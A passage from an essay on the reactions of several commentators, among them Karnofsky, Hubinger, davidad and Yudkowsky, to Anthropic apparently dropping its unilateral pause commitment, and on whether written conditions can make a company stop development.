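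Karnofsky could answer that an industry standard binds everyone and that the new policy still recommends strict protections for the whole industry. Even so, he now thinks unilateral pause commitments were never a good idea. His *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) had already suggested a preference for flexibility, arguing that early release and iteration might be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. He still believes companies should not decide these matters alone.

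Hubinger has changed his forecast more than his reasoning. According to thezvi, he now says people should give less weight to the theory behind these policies because it depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he considered extremely unlikely by the time of the rewrite. He had once predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause. Habryka's prediction market on the question had fallen to about zero by April 2026. The proposals Amodei and OpenAI made in November are close to the second step of Hubinger's plan, but Anthropic's own pause commitment, which was meant to apply in the meantime, no longer exists.

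Others also blame the political environment. The researcher known as davidad wrote that voluntary slowdowns had been a nice idea in 2024, when they might have led to a multilateral agreement, but that racing was the right choice in 2026. Sam Bowman of Anthropic said the company had misjudged what the environment would look like. Critics answer that the outcome was foreseeable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever had confidence in the policy. Campos had also warned in 2023 that competition would undermine such commitments.

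According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a member of Anthropic's board contrasted the new, more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Habryka had heard employees use the same image, so the board member's use of it makes it harder to argue that outsiders simply misunderstood.

thezvi has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. The company's delay of pretraining is the nearest it has come, though no tier required it. If the delay turned out to be long and expensive, it would show that Anthropic is willing to stop when its leaders think it should, but Hubinger's original claim was that a written condition could make a company stop.
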